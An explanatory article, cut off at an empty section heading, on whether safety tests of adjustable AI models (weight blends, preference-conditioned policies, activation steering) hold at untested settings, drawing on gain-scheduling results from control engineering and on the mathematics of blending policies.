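# Safety of interpolated and preference-conditioned AI models between the settings at which they were tested

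## Adjustable models and the few settings at which they are tested

An adjustable AI model is one whose behaviour a developer or user can change continuously after training by adjusting a number or a short list of numbers, called the setting and written λ. Training an ordinary language model produces one fixed set of weights (the billions of numerical parameters that determine what the network computes), which the developer tests and releases. An adjustable model is in effect a family of models, one for each value of λ. Developers usually run safety tests at a handful of settings, often just the two ends of the range, while users may run the model anywhere between them. How far the test results apply to the untested settings depends on how the model changes with λ, which differs between three designs.

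### Blended weights

The simplest design takes two models with the same architecture and weights θ0 and θ1, and averages them parameter by parameter:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ0 + λθ1

Weight interpolation blends two models by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with the weight set by λ. The endpoints are λ = 0, which gives the first model, and λ = 1, which gives the second. At λ = 0.3, every parameter is three tenths of the way from its value in the first model to its value in the second. Blending needs no further training, and the blend takes no more compute to run than either original model. Because a neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, the blend at λ = 0.5 does not generally give answers halfway between those of the original models.

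One motive is accuracy. Developers commonly fine-tune a pre-trained model (train it further on a narrower task) many times with different training options, keep the best version and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging the weights of the fine-tuned versions instead, and called the average a model soup. A uniform soup includes every version. To make a greedy soup, developers try adding the versions in order of accuracy, and the only criterion for keeping each one is that accuracy on held-out data does not fall.

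Another motive for blending is to repair damage done by training. Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of sample answers guide further training. This can make a model lose some of its earlier abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. To recover some of what was lost, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, blend the weights from before and after RLHF. They also give different blocks of layers their own blending ratios, so a setting can consist of several numbers even when only two models are blended. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blend a raw pre-trained model with its instruction-tuned version to restore calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The pre-trained model has never had full safety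 training, and Hu and colleagues warn that any blend a practitioner picks needs its own safety testing. Their main blends also follow an arc between the two models, whereas the formula above follows a straight line. The same setting, such as λ = 0.5, therefore produces different models under different blending rules, so a test result applies to a particular rule as well as a particular number.

To serve users who want different things, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one set of weights and fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each reward, which is a score for some quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. At run time they blend the copies in proportions that suit the user, so they don't have to train a separate model for every compromise. With N copies, the setting is a list of N non-negative numbers that sum to one. The possible models form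 a line for two copies, a triangle for three, and in general a simplex.

A related formulation works with differences. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained ones, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. Adding λτ to the pre-trained model gives the fine-tuned model at λ = 1, and a negative λ moves the model away from the task, which is one way to suppress toxic text. Several task vectors can go in at once:

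θ = θ_pre + c1τ1 + c2τ2 + … + cnτn

Here λ is the list (c1, …, cn). The two-model blend is a special case, since (1 − λ)θ0 + λθ1 equals θ0 + λ(θ1 − θ0). But the coefficients need not sum to one or stay between zero and one, and *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) allows any real number. A user can therefore leave the region between the tested models.

### Settings supplied as an input

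The second design uses one set of trained weights and takes the desired trade-off as an input, called a preference vector. The resulting model is a preference-conditioned policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that selects outputs). The practical reason to want one, according to *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024), is that it can trade off conflicting objectives at run time without the need to train or store several models.

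The input can take different forms. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write it into the prompt as ordinary text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training they vary the percentages and weight the rewards to match. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a single adjustable setting for how cautious the model should be about rare, severe harms. In the version that changes parameters directly, a small extra network converts this setting into a mixture of adjustments to the model's weights.

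Lee and colleagues point out that a weight-blending method trains only its experts, then produces the compromises between them by a rule. A preference-conditioned policy trains on compromises directly, which is an advantage, but only where training sampled the settings well. When the setting is given as text, "79%" and "80%" are different strings, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat them alike.

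### Steering strength

The third design leaves the weights alone and changes the computation while it runs. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. Activation steering adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

h → h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength and has the same role as λ. To find v for a concept such as refusal, a developer can run the model on texts that show the concept and texts that lack it, then subtract the average hidden state for the second set from the average for the first. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that a positive α pushes the output towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away.

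Steering is attractive because it takes little compute and needs no fine-tuning. Setting α = 0 gives the unmodified model, but α = 1 doesn't correspond to a second trained model, so the developer has to choose the range. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish under-steering, where the concept fails to appear in the answer, from over-steering, where the answer stops addressing the prompt coherently. Developers usually look for the usable range between the two by trying many strengths and judging full responses.

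### What has to hold, and where

A safety property is a stated requirement with a pass mark, such as a harmful-response rate below 1% on a defined set of prompts. The safety margin is the distance between the measured value and the pass mark. Here, s(λ) is the measured rate at setting λ, and Λ is the set of all settings that users may select. If a developer tests λ1, …, λk and finds that the property holds at each, the question is whether it holds for every λ in Λ.

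Any finite set of test results is logically compatible with failure at some other setting, so inferring safety at untested settings requires an extra premise about how s can behave there. Control engineers faced the same problem decades ago with gain scheduling, where they design controllers at several operating points and interpolate between them. The choice of Λ also matters. If the tests stop at λ = 1 and the interface allows 1.5, the settings beyond 1 have a tested neighbour on only one side.

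The answer also depends on which kind of property is at stake, and people run three kinds together under the word "safe".

An average failure rate does not show which prompts a model fails on. Two endpoints can both meet a 1% limit with eight harmful answers in 1,000, a rate of 0.8%, while failing on entirely different prompts. Liu and colleagues raise a related problem with average harm scores, in which very safe answers can offset a few terrible ones. They propose scoring only the worst fraction of answers, with the dial setting the size of that fraction.

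A worst-case property holds only if no prompt in the defined set produces a harmful answer, and it changes differently from an average as λ moves. Suppose the model always picks its most probable next word, so that each prompt has one answer at each setting, and a judge marks that answer harmful or harmless. The verdict on a single prompt can then change only by flipping from one label to the other. Averaging over thousands of prompts smooths out these jumps, so the average can change gradually while many prompts flip from harmless to harmful and others flip from harmful to harmless.

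The strictest kind of requirement must hold at every step of a task, such as "never delete a file outside the working folder". It suits agents, which are systems that take long series of actions such as running commands. Small violation rates add up quickly over many steps. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one.

### Shapes of the curve between two passing settings

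The harmful-response rates in this table are invented and given in per cent. The pass mark is 1%, and both endpoints pass in every row.

| Shape of the curve | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Straight | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Cliff | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interior dip in safety | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
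| Interior improvement | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A tester who measures only the endpoints gets identical numbers for the flat curve and the dip. One more test, at λ = 0.5, would distinguish them. But a curve that stays at 0.4% except for a spike to 5% between λ = 0.55 and λ = 0.7 would match the flat row in all five columns.

The cliff in this table is harmless because both of its levels pass. Any curve that only rises or only falls is safe between two passing endpoints, since it never exceeds the larger of the two values. A cliff is dangerous when it lies past the edge of the tested range. If its upper level were 4% and the developer tested only λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, the results would not reveal the failure at higher λ.

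Two safe models can have an unsafe one between them even when the properties that determine safety change steadily. In a toy example, a harmful answer requires both willingness to help with a bad request and the competence to do it. As λ goes from 0 to 1, willingness falls linearly from 1 to 0 and competence rises linearly from 0 to 1. If the two are independent, the harmful-response rate is λ(1 − λ). This is zero at λ = 0, where the model is too incompetent to do harm, and at λ = 1, where it always refuses, but 25% at the midpoint.

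### Linear mode connectivity

The best-known reason for optimism about weight blending is linear mode connectivity. Two trained networks have this property if the loss (the error score that training minimises) stays low along the straight line between their weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) define it in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* using the barrier height, which is the highest error anywhere on the line minus the average of the two endpoint errors. The networks are linearly connected if the barrier height is roughly zero.

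Other authors measure the barrier differently, and the choice matters when the endpoints are unequal. Suppose the error is 10% at λ = 0, 17% at λ = 0.5 and 18% at λ = 1, never exceeds 18%, and is furthest from the straight line between the endpoint values at the midpoint. Frankle and colleagues' formula gives a barrier of 4 points (18 minus 14). The barrier is 3 points (17 minus 14) when measured against the straight line, which is how "barrier" is used from here on. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, compare the path with the worse endpoint, which gives a barrier of zero. Their version is convenient for a pass-or-fail question, because if the measure is the safety rate itself and no blend does worse than the worse endpoint, every blend between two passing endpoints also passes.

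In practice, researchers establish "no barrier" by sampling blends and allowing some tolerance. Frankle and colleagues evaluate 30 evenly spaced blends and count a rise in error of less than two percentage points as no rise. That tolerance is reasonable for image classifiers, but if a harmful-response rate has to stay under 1%, it is twice that limit.

The main reason to expect connectivity between fine-tuned models is that they started from the same pre-trained model. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged, so two networks trained separately may store the same feature in different places, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model mostly keep its arrangement, and their weights also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on the loss at the midpoint between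 two models, which can exceed the average of the two models' losses by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between their weights.

All of this concerns one measure on one dataset, and low loss there does not guarantee a good result on any other measure. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A model that merely checks for shared words can do well on ordinary test pairs and still get the second case wrong, so researchers build diagnostic sets to expose the shortcut. Average loss on ordinary text can hide failures on safety prompts in much the same way. If safety prompts make up one example in 10,000, raising the loss on them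 from 1 to 5 raises the overall average by 0.0004, which is too little to see on a plot of average loss.

The property therefore has to hold separately for each measure that matters. For rewarded soups, Rame and colleagues propose as a working hypothesis that a blend should score at least the weighted average of its parents' scores on every reward. Where this holds exactly for a reward that is itself the safety measure, no blend can score below both parents. But a reward model's average score is usually a stand-in for the safety property, and the hypothesis could hold for the stand-in while the safety property fails.

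## Gain scheduling: stable controllers whose blend is unstable

Feedback control means measuring what a machine is doing and using the difference from what it should be doing to correct it. An autopilot that holds an aircraft level reads the pitch angle many times a second and moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, to oppose any error. Engineers call the machine the "plant" and the rule that turns measurements into commands the "controller". A simple controller multiplies each measured quantity by a fixed number, called a gain, and adds the results.

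The most basic requirement is stability, which means that the deviation caused by a small disturbance, such as a gust, must die away. If the gains are badly proportioned, each correction overshoots and the swings grow. In a linear system, whose equations contain only sums of the variables times constants, every motion is built from terms of the form e^(st), where t is time and each s is called an eigenvalue. The system is stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and a computer can find the eigenvalues almost instantly.

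One set of controller gains rarely suits an aircraft in all flight conditions. The force from a given elevator movement grows with dynamic pressure (half the air density times the speed squared), so gains that work on approach to landing can be far too strong in fast flight. The standard solution is gain scheduling, which Kaminer, Pascoal and colleagues (1995) describe for an airplane in *A Velocity Algorithm for the Implementation of Gain-scheduled Controllers*. Engineers pick operating points across the flight envelope, the set of conditions in which the airplane is expected to fly. At each point, they approximate the aircraft by linear equations and design a controller. They then interpolate the gains between the points as a function of dynamic pressure, Mach number, altitude or angle of attack.

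Gain scheduling works in jet engines, submarines and aircraft. But Shamma and Athans (1991), in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, point out that excellent designs at the operating points don't guarantee any property of the overall design, not "even nominal stability", and that engineers infer its properties from extensive simulation. Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, report that practitioners usually interpolate linearly and add more designs until the points in between look satisfactory. Leith and Leithead found few theoretical results on linear interpolation. They say the method is popular partly because safety certification often rests on linear methods, and new certification procedures for nonlinear methods could be prohibitively expensive to develop.

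### A failing blend, worked by hand

The smallest useful example keeps the plant fixed and blends only the controller, as a user does with the slider on an adjustable model. Let y be a position, and suppose the command u sets the rate at which acceleration changes:

y''' = u, with u = −(a y'' + b y' + c y)

The controller is the list of three gains (a, b, c). Substituting y = e^(st) gives s³ + as² + bs + c = 0. By the Routh–Hurwitz condition, the loop is stable exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab is greater than c. A swing that neither grows nor shrinks has s = iω, which requires ω² = b and aω² = c, and therefore ab = c, the boundary of stability.

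A gentle controller with (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0.5) has ab = 1, and an aggressive one with (10, 10, 50) has ab = 100. Both meet the stability condition ab > c by a factor of two. Their weighted average, with weight λ on the aggressive controller, has a = b = 1 + 9λ and c = 0.5 + 49.5λ.

| λ | a = b | ab | c | ab/c | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.61 | 5.45 | 0.66 | no |
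| 0.2 | 2.8 | 7.84 | 10.4 | 0.75 | no |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 13.69 | 15.35 | 0.89 | no |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 21.16 | 20.3 | 1.04 | yes |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 | 25.25 | 1.20 | yes |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 2.00 | yes |

An engineer who tested both ends and the midpoint would find the system stable at all three. Yet at λ = 0.2, any disturbance sets off an oscillation that doubles in size about every 6.4 time units. The system is unstable wherever 81λ² − 31.5λ + 0.5 is negative, from about λ = 0.017 to 0.372, which is more than a third of the range. The stability test fails there because c rises linearly with λ and almost immediately overtakes the product ab, which is quadratic in λ and grows slowly at first.

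More margin at the ends would have prevented this. Suppose both controllers keep the same a and b but have c reduced so that ab/c equals some factor k. The worst blend, at λ = 1/11, is then stable if k exceeds 3.025. That threshold rises with the distance between the controllers. If a and b are r times larger in the second controller than in the first, the threshold is (r + 1)²/(4r), which is 1.125 for r = 2, 3.025 for r = 10 and about 25.5 for r = 100. A factor of two is therefore more than enough for controllers as close as r = 2, but too little for those as far apart as r = 10. Adding a third controller at (3.16, 3.16, 5), also with a factor of two, and interpolating from the first controller to the third and then from the third to the second would make every blend stable. Unlike testing an extra setting on the old line, this changes which controllers lie in between.

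### Failures in the control literature

Chang and Rasmussen give an even smaller example in *Stable Controller Interpolation for LPV Systems* (2008). In engineers' notation, where s stands for differentiation, the plant is 1/(s + 1) and the two controllers are K1 = −1/(s + 0.5) and K2 = −1/(s − 0.5). Each stabilises the plant. Their blend adds the controllers' outputs, with weight α on K1 and 1 − α on K2. The closed loop has the characteristic polynomial s³ + s² + 0.75s + (0.25 − α). Its last term is negative when α is above 0.25, so the blend is unstable from there until α reaches 1, where K2 drops out.

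K2 is unstable by itself, and only feedback through the plant stabilizes it. Blending reduces K2's share of the command, which weakens that feedback, so K2's internal state keeps growing. At α = 0.99, the blend is still unstable, even though 99% of the weight is on K1, which works well alone. In this example, no stability margin at K1 helps, because the instability begins immediately next to it.

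Larger controllers have the same problem. Stoustrup and Komareji, in *A Parameterization of Observer-Based Controllers* (2009), take a third-order system that is unstable without control, with eigenvalues of −1.3195 and 0.1453 ± 1.0314i. The system has one measured output, so each controller includes an observer, a running model that estimates the quantities no sensor measures. They design two controllers that each stabilise the system, then interpolate their entries in the ordinary way. Their plot of the closed-loop eigenvalues along the path shows some crossing into the unstable half of the plane and returning before the other end.

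Choosing more carefully what to average does not solve the problem in general either. In *LPV Controller Interpolation for Improved Gain-Scheduling Control Performance*, Wu and Kim (2002) list three common methods: averaging poles, zeros and gains; averaging solutions of the design equations; and averaging the matrices of controllers in a standardised form. They write that all three are intuitively appealing but "could generate destabilizing controllers".

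### Interpolating the proof instead of the gains

Stoustrup and Komareji's proposed repair uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that proves a system stable by falling along every path the system can take. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy, so it must settle at the bottom. For a linear system, the function can take the form V(x) = xᵀXx, where x is the list of quantities that describe the system's state and X is a positive definite matrix, which makes V positive everywhere except at rest.

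The plant is x' = Ax + Bu, and the two controllers are u = F0x and u = F1x.

1. For each controller, find a matrix, X0 or X1, whose energy function falls under that controller.
2. Invert both matrices, giving Y0 and Y1. The condition that energy falls becomes (A + BF0)Y0 + Y0(A + BF0)ᵀ < 0, and likewise for F1 and Y1. Here "< 0" means negative definite. Call the two left-hand sides Q0 and Q1.
3. Average the inverses: Y(λ) = (1 − λ)Y0 + λY1.
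4. Choose the intermediate gains so that F(λ)Y(λ) = (1 − λ)F0Y0 + λF1Y1.
5. Put F(λ) and Y(λ) into the condition from step 2. The left-hand side comes out as exactly (1 − λ)Q0 + λQ1, an average of two negative definite matrices, which is itself negative definite.

Each intermediate controller therefore has its own energy function and its own proof. After the inversion in step 2, the gains appear only in the product FY. Averaging that product keeps the whole condition linear, whereas averaging F alone does not. For the observer half of a controller, Stoustrup and Komareji interpolate the Lyapunov matrices themselves rather than their inverses. In their third-order example, the new path is stable throughout.

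The recipe also works on the triple integrator above. With x = (y, y', y''), suitable inverse matrices are:

Y0 = [2, 0, −1; 0, 1, 0; −1, 0, 1]

Y1 = [0.002, 0, −0.01; 0, 0.01, 0; −0.01, 0, 0.1]

These keep the energy from rising, which is slightly weaker than the strict fall the proof requires, but the Routh–Hurwitz test can confirm the result directly. At λ = 0.2 the recipe gives gains of about (1.20, 1.02, 0.60) instead of (2.8, 2.8, 10.4). Now ab (1.22) exceeds c (0.60), and ab/c stays at two or more along the whole path. At the midpoint the gains are only (1.69, 1.09, 0.85), so most of the move towards the aggressive controller happens near λ = 1. As with weight blending, the same λ refers to a different blend under each rule.

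If one energy function V works for both controllers, Y0 and Y1 are the same and step 4 reduces to the plain average, F(λ) = (1 − λ)F0 + λF1. We can also show directly that this blend is stable, because at any state the rate at which V changes is the weighted average of its rates under the two controllers, both of which are negative. The blend stays stable however quickly λ changes, because the same energy keeps falling. The two triple-integrator controllers cannot share a function of this form, because if they did, the blend at 0.2 would be stable.

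Shared functions exist for some real machines. In *Gain Scheduling Control of Gas Turbine Engines*, Pakmehr, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2012) scheduled a small turboshaft engine over five equilibrium points, from idle at about 7 newtons of thrust to full power at about 256. They linearised the engine and controller at 20 conditions, ten of them away from equilibrium, and used software to find a single matrix that satisfied all 20 inequalities. The proof covers every average of those 20 linear systems. It applies to the engine only if the engine's behaviour always falls within the set of those averages, which is an assumption about the model.

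Looking for a shared function is a conservative test of stability. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) uses one to certify a whole interval of gains for safety filters, which adjust a controller's commands to keep a system within safe limits. The certified interval lies inside the truly stable one and may leave out some stable gains. Failing to find a shared function is therefore not evidence that the blend is unsafe.

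### Youla interpolation

Another repair is to blend the controllers in a different form. The Youla parameterization, also called Youla–Kučera, describes every controller that stabilises a given plant in terms of one nominal controller and an adjustable stable component Q, and any stable Q gives a stabilising controller. An engineer can therefore convert each controller to its Q, blend the Qs, and convert back. A weighted sum of stable systems is stable, so the blend stabilises the plant at every fixed setting.

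Chang and Rasmussen's small example shows why this helps. The plant there is stable by itself, so the nominal controller can be "do nothing", and Q is K/(1 − PK), where P is the plant. The conversion gives:

Q1 = −(s + 1)/(s² + 1.5s + 1.5)

Q2 = −(s + 1)/(s² + 0.5s + 0.5)

Both denominators are quadratics with only positive coefficients, which is enough for stability. The unstable internal state that made the plain blend fail is gone, because Q describes how the controller behaves with the loop already closed.

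Chang and Rasmussen demonstrate the full method on a simulated system of four connected water tanks, where changing two valves alters how the levels respond to the pumps. They design one controller for each of two valve settings, using different methods and different numbers of internal states. Each controller works at its own setting but destabilises the system at the other. The interpolated controller matches each original at the setting it was designed for, and it regulates the levels while the valve settings change rapidly.

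In *Multi-Variable and Multi-Objective Gain-Scheduled Control Based on Youla-Kucera Parameterization*, Atoui, Sename and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to blends of controllers that are themselves scheduled, and tested it on the steering of a real Renault ZOE. They proved stability for any blending signal, including one that jumps. Engineers can also add or remove a controller without redesigning the others. But the conversion to Q uses the plant's equations, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the car.

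### When the setting moves

Everything so far, apart from the shared energy function and some of the Youla designs, concerns settings that stay still. Aircraft accelerate and climb, so their settings move, and a system can be stable at every fixed setting and unstable in motion. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, illustrate this with a two-variable system whose equations rotate as time passes. With an angle θ as the setting and g as a constant, its matrix is:

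A(θ) = [−1 + g cos²θ, 1 − g sinθ cosθ; −1 − g sinθ cosθ, −1 + g sin²θ]

The eigenvalues don't depend on θ. For g = 1.5 they are −0.25 ± 0.66i, so the motion at any fixed setting decays like e^(−0.25t). If θ equals t, so that the setting advances by one radian per unit of time, one solution is x = e^(0.5t)(cos t, −sin t), whose magnitude doubles every 1.4 time units, and tests at fixed settings would miss this growth even if they covered every value of θ.

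The instability arises because a stable system can temporarily amplify a disturbance before the disturbance decays, and if the setting keeps changing at the right moment, the state is always in its growing phase. Rewriting the equations in a frame that rotates with the setting gives the exact speeds at which this system is unstable. For g = 1.5, the system is stable if θ moves more slowly than about 0.29 radians per unit of time, unstable from there to about 1.71, and stable again above that.

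For general systems, Shamma and Athans prove a slow-variation condition. Suppose that at every fixed setting the system passes through, a disturbance after time t is at most m·e^(−μt) times its initial size, with the same m and μ for all settings. The system is then stable as the setting moves if its matrix changes at a rate below μ²/(4m ln m). The proof divides time into blocks of length 2(ln m)/μ and treats the setting as frozen within each. The matrix's drift within a block reduces the decay rate by at most half, and the remaining half is just enough to cancel the overshoot m by the end of the block. The range of settings can be arbitrarily wide if the system crosses it slowly enough. If m = 1, disturbances never grow, so the system is stable at any speed.

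This condition is sufficient but often very cautious. In the rotating example, m is about 2.65 and μ is 0.25, so the theorem allows θ to move at about 0.004 radians per unit of time, roughly one-seventieth of the true limit. The bound is this low because it must hold even if every growing phase lines up in the worst direction, which does not happen in most systems.

In the 1991 paper, Shamma and Athans extend the result to robustness and performance. They require that the matrices and their rates of change be bounded, that the system, including its modelling errors, be exponentially stable at every frozen setting with the same constants, and that the variation be slow enough. For nonlinear plants, *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems* (Shamma and Athans, 1988) turns two rules of thumb into conditions. The scheduling variable should "vary slowly" and should "capture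 the plant's nonlinearities". The resulting stability is local, so it holds only if the state starts near its resting point and disturbances stay small. The resting point also moves with the setting. *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics* (2019) derives an extra term, proportional to how fast the setting changes, that can push the state out of the region where the design is valid.

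Leith and Leithead report that papers widely justify designs by citing results that hold when the setting changes slowly, but rarely calculate how slow the change must be for the system at hand, perhaps because the quantities involved are hard to evaluate. They also note that the more of the fixed designs' robustness the system must keep while the setting changes, the slower that change must be.

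A related problem arises when the setting depends on the system's own output. Kaminer and colleagues use an underwater vehicle whose drag grows with the square of its speed v. In simplified units, v' = −v² + u. For each target speed v0, they take a controller that gives the characteristic polynomial s² + βs + 1, which is stable for any positive β. The obvious way to schedule this controller is to replace v0 in its formula with the measured speed. The gain then changes with every disturbance, and linearising the result gives s² + (β − 2v0)s + 1. The vehicle is therefore unstable at any target speed above β/2, even though the fixed controller designed for that speed is stable.

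The way a controller represents its internal state matters for the same reason. Two controllers that behave identically at every fixed setting can behave differently when the setting changes, because they store their internal state in different coordinates. Shamma and Athans note that the choice of coordinates can determine whether the system is stable.

### Margins wide enough to meet

A test at one setting can support a claim about nearby settings if the controller designed there tolerates a known amount of error in the plant's equations. Moving a little way from the tested setting changes those equations a little, and the engineer can count that change as part of the error. Each controller then works in a neighbourhood of its tested setting, and if the neighbourhoods together cover the range, every setting has at least one controller that works there.

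Cheng and Ugrinovskii (2015), in *Gain-scheduled Leader-follower Tracking Control for Interconnected Parameter Varying Systems*, apply this to a numerical example, a ring of 21 masses joined by springs and dampers in which 20 masses must follow the motion of one leader. Springs also tie each mass to a wall, and a setting ρ between −1 and 1 changes their stiffness from 3.8 newtons per metre at one end of the range to 1.0 at the other. They design controllers at ρ = −1, −0.333, 0.333 and 1. Each design tolerates a change of 0.3111 in the system matrix, and the matrix changes by 0.467 per unit of ρ, so each design tolerates a change in ρ of about 0.667. No setting is more than 0.333 from a design point, so this is twice the tolerance needed to cover the range.

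Where two neighbourhoods overlap, both designs come with matrices that satisfy the same linear condition, so an average of the two satisfies it as well. Cheng and Ugrinovskii interpolate the matrices there and derive the gains from the result, much as in Stoustrup and Komareji's repair. The resulting controller changes smoothly and has a proof at every fixed setting. For a moving setting, they add an explicit limit on how fast it can change. In their example the limit is about 1.75 per second, and the simulated setting never changes faster than 1 per second. This guarantee is loose too, since the theory bounds the tracking cost at 329 and the simulated cost was 39.8.

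Wu and Kim apply a similar idea to a magnetic bearing, which holds a spinning rotor in place without contact. Using one energy function for all speeds from 315 to 1,100 radians per second gave a performance bound that they call quite conservative. They therefore split the range into overlapping parts, such as 315–720 and 700–1,100, gave each part its own function, and joined the functions across the overlap. How much neighbouring functions may differ depends on how quickly the rotor can change speed. If it changes very slowly, the parts can be designed almost independently.

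### What carries over to neural networks

The triple integrator has only three gains and exactly known equations, yet blending two comfortably stable controllers for it gives an unstable controller at some settings, even though the midpoint is stable. Good results at the tested settings therefore do not guarantee good results between them, even in a system this simple. The control examples do not show that blended language models are often unsafe between tested settings, which only measurements of language models could show.

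Distance matters for AI models as well. If the harmful-response rate is 0.5% at both ends of a blend and the limit is 1%, there is also a factor of two to spare, but how much reassurance this gives depends on how quickly the rate can change over the distance between the models. Representation matters too. Averaging the weights of two networks can fail because their hidden units are in different orders, which is similar to the problem of blending controllers whose states are written in different coordinates.

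A fixed-setting test matches how a user runs a chat model if λ stays constant for the whole conversation. It matches less well if software changes the steering strength from word to word, or sets it from the model's own output, because text produced at one strength then becomes input at another. The control results don't show that this will cause harm, but they do show that testing each strength separately wouldn't be enough to find out.

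Most of these remedies do not transfer to language models because they require the plant's equations. An engineer can check whether λ = 0.2 is stable by comparing 7.84 with 10.4, and can find every failing setting by solving a quadratic. No such formula gives a language model's harmful-response rate as a function of λ. A developer has to build the blend, run it on thousands of prompts and have a judge mark the answers, and the result is only an estimate for one setting, with sampling error. Harmfulness also depends on the prompts chosen and on who or what judges the answers, whereas stability is a precisely defined property of the system alone.

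The proofs also rely on the stability condition being linear in the blended gains when the controllers share an energy function, so any weighted average of two gains that meet the condition also meets it. A network's output is not linear in its weights, and "refuses dangerous requests" has no known energy function that decreases under both parent models. Covering a range with overlapping margins is the easiest remedy to imagine for a network, because it requires only a measured margin at each tested setting and a bound on how fast the safety measure changes between settings. Cheng and Ugrinovskii could get that bound from the stiffness of a spring, which has no obvious counterpart in a network.

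## What mathematics says about blending two safe policies

No known formula gives a blended language model's harm rate, but the mathematical rule used for blending limits what can happen between the endpoints. A developer can blend two policies by choosing one at random for each task, by averaging their actions, by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, or by averaging their weights.

| Blending rule | What can happen if both endpoints have an average harm rate of 1% or less | Condition that gives a guarantee |
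|---|---|---|
| Random choice for each episode | Every blend is at 1% or less | None |
| Averaged actions | A blend can fail every time | Safe actions form a convex set in every state |
| Averaged log-probabilities | A blend can be far above 1% | The endpoints give answers similar probabilities |
| Averaged weights | A blend can be far above 1% | Outputs are almost linear in the weights, and the endpoints behave alike |

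### Choosing one policy at random

An episode is one complete task or conversation. Suppose that software draws a random number at the start of each episode, then uses policy 1 with probability λ and policy 0 otherwise, without switching until the episode ends. If the endpoints have average harm rates H0 and H1, the blend's rate is

H(λ) = (1 − λ)H0 + λH1

This is never above the larger of H0 and H1, so if both endpoints meet a limit on average harm, the blend meets it at every setting. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses a general form of this fact, that the value of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their separate values. Strict rules that both policies follow also hold for the blend. If neither policy ever deletes a file outside the working folder, the blend never does, because each of its episodes could have come from one of the two policies.

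Even here, some limits that hold at both endpoints do not hold for the blend. Suppose the earlier endpoints, which fail on different sets of 8 prompts in 1,000, each always give the same answer to the same prompt. Retrying then gains nothing at either endpoint. At λ = 0.5 the average harm rate is still 0.8%, but a user who retries each prompt 20 times will almost certainly get a harmful answer on all 16 prompts, or 1.6%.

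A blend can also exceed a limit on the worst answers that both policies meet. If each answer's harm is scored from 0 to 10, the average over the worst 1% of answers is a tail measure of the kind Liu and colleagues use in training. In one example, policy 0 always scores 5, and policy 1 scores 10 once in 200 answers and 0 otherwise, so both average 5 over their worst 1%. At λ = 0.5, a quarter of the blend's worst 1% are tens and the rest are fives, for an average of 6.25. This average rises to about 7.5 at λ = 0.99, then drops back to 5 at λ = 1.

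The guarantee also depends on drawing only once per episode. In another invented example, two agents must move a file. Agent 0 copies it to drive X, then wipes drive Y and deletes the original. Agent 1 copies it to Y, then wipes X and deletes the original. Each agent is safe on its own. If the software draws again before the second step, and the agent drawn follows its own script regardless of which agent took the first step, the file is lost with probability 2λ(1 − λ), or one half at the midpoint.

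Mixing step by step can reproduce the once-per-episode blend, but only if the software keeps each policy's weight proportional to its original share times the probability that it would have produced the steps so far. Once the copy is on drive X, for example, agent 1's weight is zero, because agent 1 would never have put it there. *Routing by Reaching* (2026) applies this correction to models that build an object in stages, and finds that mixing the stages without it produces a distribution substantially further from the intended one.

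Choosing at random which of two language models supplies each token (a word or piece of a word) is the same as averaging their next-token probabilities. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that most earlier methods for combining models average next-token probabilities, and that this gives a biased approximation to averaging the models' probabilities for whole answers.

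With a random choice, however, a user who asks for a model halfway between terse and chatty gets a terse one half the time and a chatty one the other half, rather than a compromise. The other blending rules produce behaviour that neither endpoint has, so they lose the safety guarantee.

### Averaging actions

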